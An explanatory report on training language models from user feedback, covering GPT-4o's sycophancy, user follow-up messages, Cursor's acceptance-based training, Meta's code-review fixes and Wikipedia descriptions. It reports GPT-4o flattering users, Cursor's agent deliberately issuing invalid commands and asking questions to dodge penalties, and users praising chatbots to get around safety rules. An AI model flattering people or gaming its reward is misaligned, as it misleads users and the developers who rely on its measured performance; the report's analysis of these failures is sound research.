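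OpenAI tested the update before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. A model that flatters people will do well in an A/B test based on thumbs ratings and preferences if people like flattery at the time.

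In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Similarly, customers in the shopping experiment were satisfied with a chatbot until they learned what they had bought.

OpenAI afterwards said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to introduce a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also lists changes to training and to the model's system prompt.

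This is OpenAI's explanation of its own failure. The company didn't publish a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the data caused. In Meta's trial, by contrast, the models differed only in the weight given to hearts.

### What users write next

Users can criticise a reply in their next message, as when a customer answers a shop's reply with "But when will I get my money?" Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined such messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction, and praise was rare.

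Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, people trying to get around a model's safety rules used praise to encourage the model. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from WildChat, found that users also objected to correct refusals. It found that about 86% of neutral follow-up messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

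Feedback is hard to detect automatically. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o mini detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Liu and colleagues nevertheless needed automatic labels to collect enough training data. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had GPT-4o mini write better replies, either from the original request alone or from the request and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on the new replies. The table gives the results for one of them, Vicuna, with data from WildChat.

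| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies, praised ones favoured over criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. A complaint can also mention something nobody could have inferred from the first message. If a customer asks how to return a kettle and then says that she is moving house next week, a reply to her first message shouldn't mention the move.

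The other model, Mistral, improved on both benchmarks under every method that used new replies. On WildBench it scored highest with randomly chosen requests and lowest when GPT-4o mini had been given the complaint. As at eBay, much of the gain came from copying a better system, and the users' feedback added little to the gain or even reduced it.

### Accepted and rejected code

AI code editors suggest the next lines while a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study of GitHub's assistant, Copilot, in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw. But a rejection may not mean the suggestion was bad. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source training system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press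 Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer is still reading it.

The company Cursor trains its suggestion model directly on such records. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

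0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor releases a new version and collects data for the next one within about two hours. Each training step therefore uses reactions to the current model, and Cursor doesn't have to reweight old logs.

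The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The new model therefore interrupted programmers less often but didn't give them more useful code. Cursor compares the new model with the previous one and doesn't describe a randomised test.

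Focusing heavily on the acceptance rate can also favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. Suppose one model offers 100 suggestions of 10 characters each, and programmers accept 40 and keep them all. Another offers 100 suggestions of 60 characters each, and programmers accept 25 but later delete half of that text. The first model has the higher acceptance rate but leaves 400 characters in the final code, while the second leaves 750.

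GitHub therefore also measures how many accepted characters programmers keep. It reports a 20% increase in this number for its new model and a 12% higher acceptance rate, and states that it releases models only after significant improvements in A/B tests. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote longer suggestions but filled them with unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't report how often programmers keep accepted code or how closely this correlates with the acceptance rate. Programmers may also keep code because they haven't noticed its errors.

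By spring 2026, Cursor was also using live user behaviour to train a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on its own. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are the most relevant measures in any of the code reports, because they record what happened after the output was used. But the post gives no sample size, margin of error or minimum time an edit had to remain. The new version also responded 10% faster, which may have made users less dissatisfied.

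A company that leaves awkward cases out of the feedback it collects can also teach a model to produce more of them. Cursor at first discarded every case in which its agent issued an invalid command. The agent then learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures never counted against it. In another case, the reward depended partly on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

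### AI fixes for review comments at Meta

Engineers at Meta review one another's code before it goes into use. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a system that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a change to the code, which the code's author can accept. It was trained on past comments and the changes that code authors made in response, so each example combines a critique with an edit.

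Engineers had produced these pairs in their ordinary work, but many weren't suitable for training. Experts kept 2,900 of the first 5,000 or so. They removed comments that didn't ask for a change and changes that didn't address the comment, and separated out code that addressed other comments. Contractors then spent 14 weeks enlarging the set to 18,000. A classifier trained on their decisions selected another 46,000 in less than a day, with 79% accuracy.

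Maddila and colleagues first tested the system with GPT-4o, in two randomised trials against a control group without AI fixes.

| Change compared with no AI fixes | Fixes shown to reviewers and authors | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time that code spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.03) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time that reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
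| Share of actionable comments with an applied fix | 10.7% | 10.5% |

The last row gives rates for the groups with AI fixes, since the control groups had none to apply. In the first trial, reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes to their own comments, which slowed them down. This slowdown would not have been visible in a record of accepted fixes, because authors applied about the same share in both trials. The second result is reassuring but doesn't prove the delay disappeared. Its p-value implies a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so a 5% increase in review time would be compatible with the data.

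Meta then gave all its engineers a Llama model fine-tuned on the first 2,900 pairs, and later one trained on 64,000. The share of comments with an applied fix rose to 16.1% and then to 19.7%. Meta released the models one after another without a control group, so changes in the work or in engineers' familiarity with the tool may have contributed to these increases. But in a separate test on 206 examples, the first Llama model reproduced the human change exactly in 63% of cases and the second in 68%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. This is fairly good evidence that carefully selected comments and edits from ordinary work can improve a model. Meta used acceptance only to measure success, so these results don't show whether training on it would help.

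Many code authors copied a fix into their own editor instead of clicking "Accept", so the researchers searched the final code for matching lines. A fix they had used could still count as discarded if they renamed a variable or moved the code.

### What logged edits reveal

*Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant et al., 2026) reports a pilot in which volunteer editors could use AI-written descriptions of articles, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon. Over six weeks, the app offered suggestions to 375 editors for 3,968 articles. Editors who agreed to extra logging accepted 23% of the suggestions unchanged, changed 14% before publishing and rejected 62%. The rejections include suggestions that editors never opened, so a model trained on them would learn partly from people who hadn't read its output.

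Other volunteers graded the published descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions accepted unchanged averaged 4.2, and edited ones averaged 4.1. Editors presumably changed the weaker suggestions, so these averages don't show whether the edits helped.

Scores also varied with the editor's experience. Descriptions chosen by people with fewer than 50 previous edits averaged 3.6, compared with 4.4 for those chosen by more experienced editors. A developer could therefore give more weight to acceptances by experienced users. The app showed its two suggestions in random order so that position would not favour either one. Editors who used a suggestion picked the model's first choice 65% of the time, and graders scored those descriptions slightly higher, at 4.2 compared with 4.0.

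The comparisons with human writing are correlational. Graders would have reverted 2.3% of the accepted suggestions and 15% of descriptions that people wrote without seeing a suggestion, but the first figure excludes suggestions that editors didn't accept. In the group with suggestions, 15.8% of editors returned after 14 days, compared with 14.7% in a control group. The report doesn't state whether the assignment was random or whether the difference could be chance. The pilot shows how people used the model, but not whether training on their edits would improve it, because the team didn't retrain it.

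When a company pays experts to make edits, it has to decide which outputs they should see. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, prove that the best rule sends an output to the editor when

chance of an edit > α + β × cost of checking

A larger α means fewer wasted checks, and β rises when the budget is tight. In practice, a small model estimates the chance that the editor will change an output, and it learns from the outputs the editor has checked. If the editor confirms too many outputs unchanged, α rises.

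The researchers tested this on questions with known answers, counting each wrong answer from a language model as an "edit". When five of every ten answers could be checked, the method generally missed fewer errors than a large language model choosing which answers to check. Nobody corrected the answers by hand, and the researchers didn't measure whether training on corrections would improve a model.

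They could count the missed errors only because the benchmarks included the right answers. A shop that checks 100 of its 1,000 daily replies sees no edits for the other 900. If employees correct 60 of the 100, a developer can't conclude that 60% of all replies are faulty, because the system selected suspicious replies for checking. The system also learns which replies need an edit only from the checked ones, so it may keep missing a type of error that it never sends to an editor. The shop could have an employee check 50 of the skipped replies at random. If five needed a correction, the share of all skipped replies that need one would probably be between 3% and 22%.
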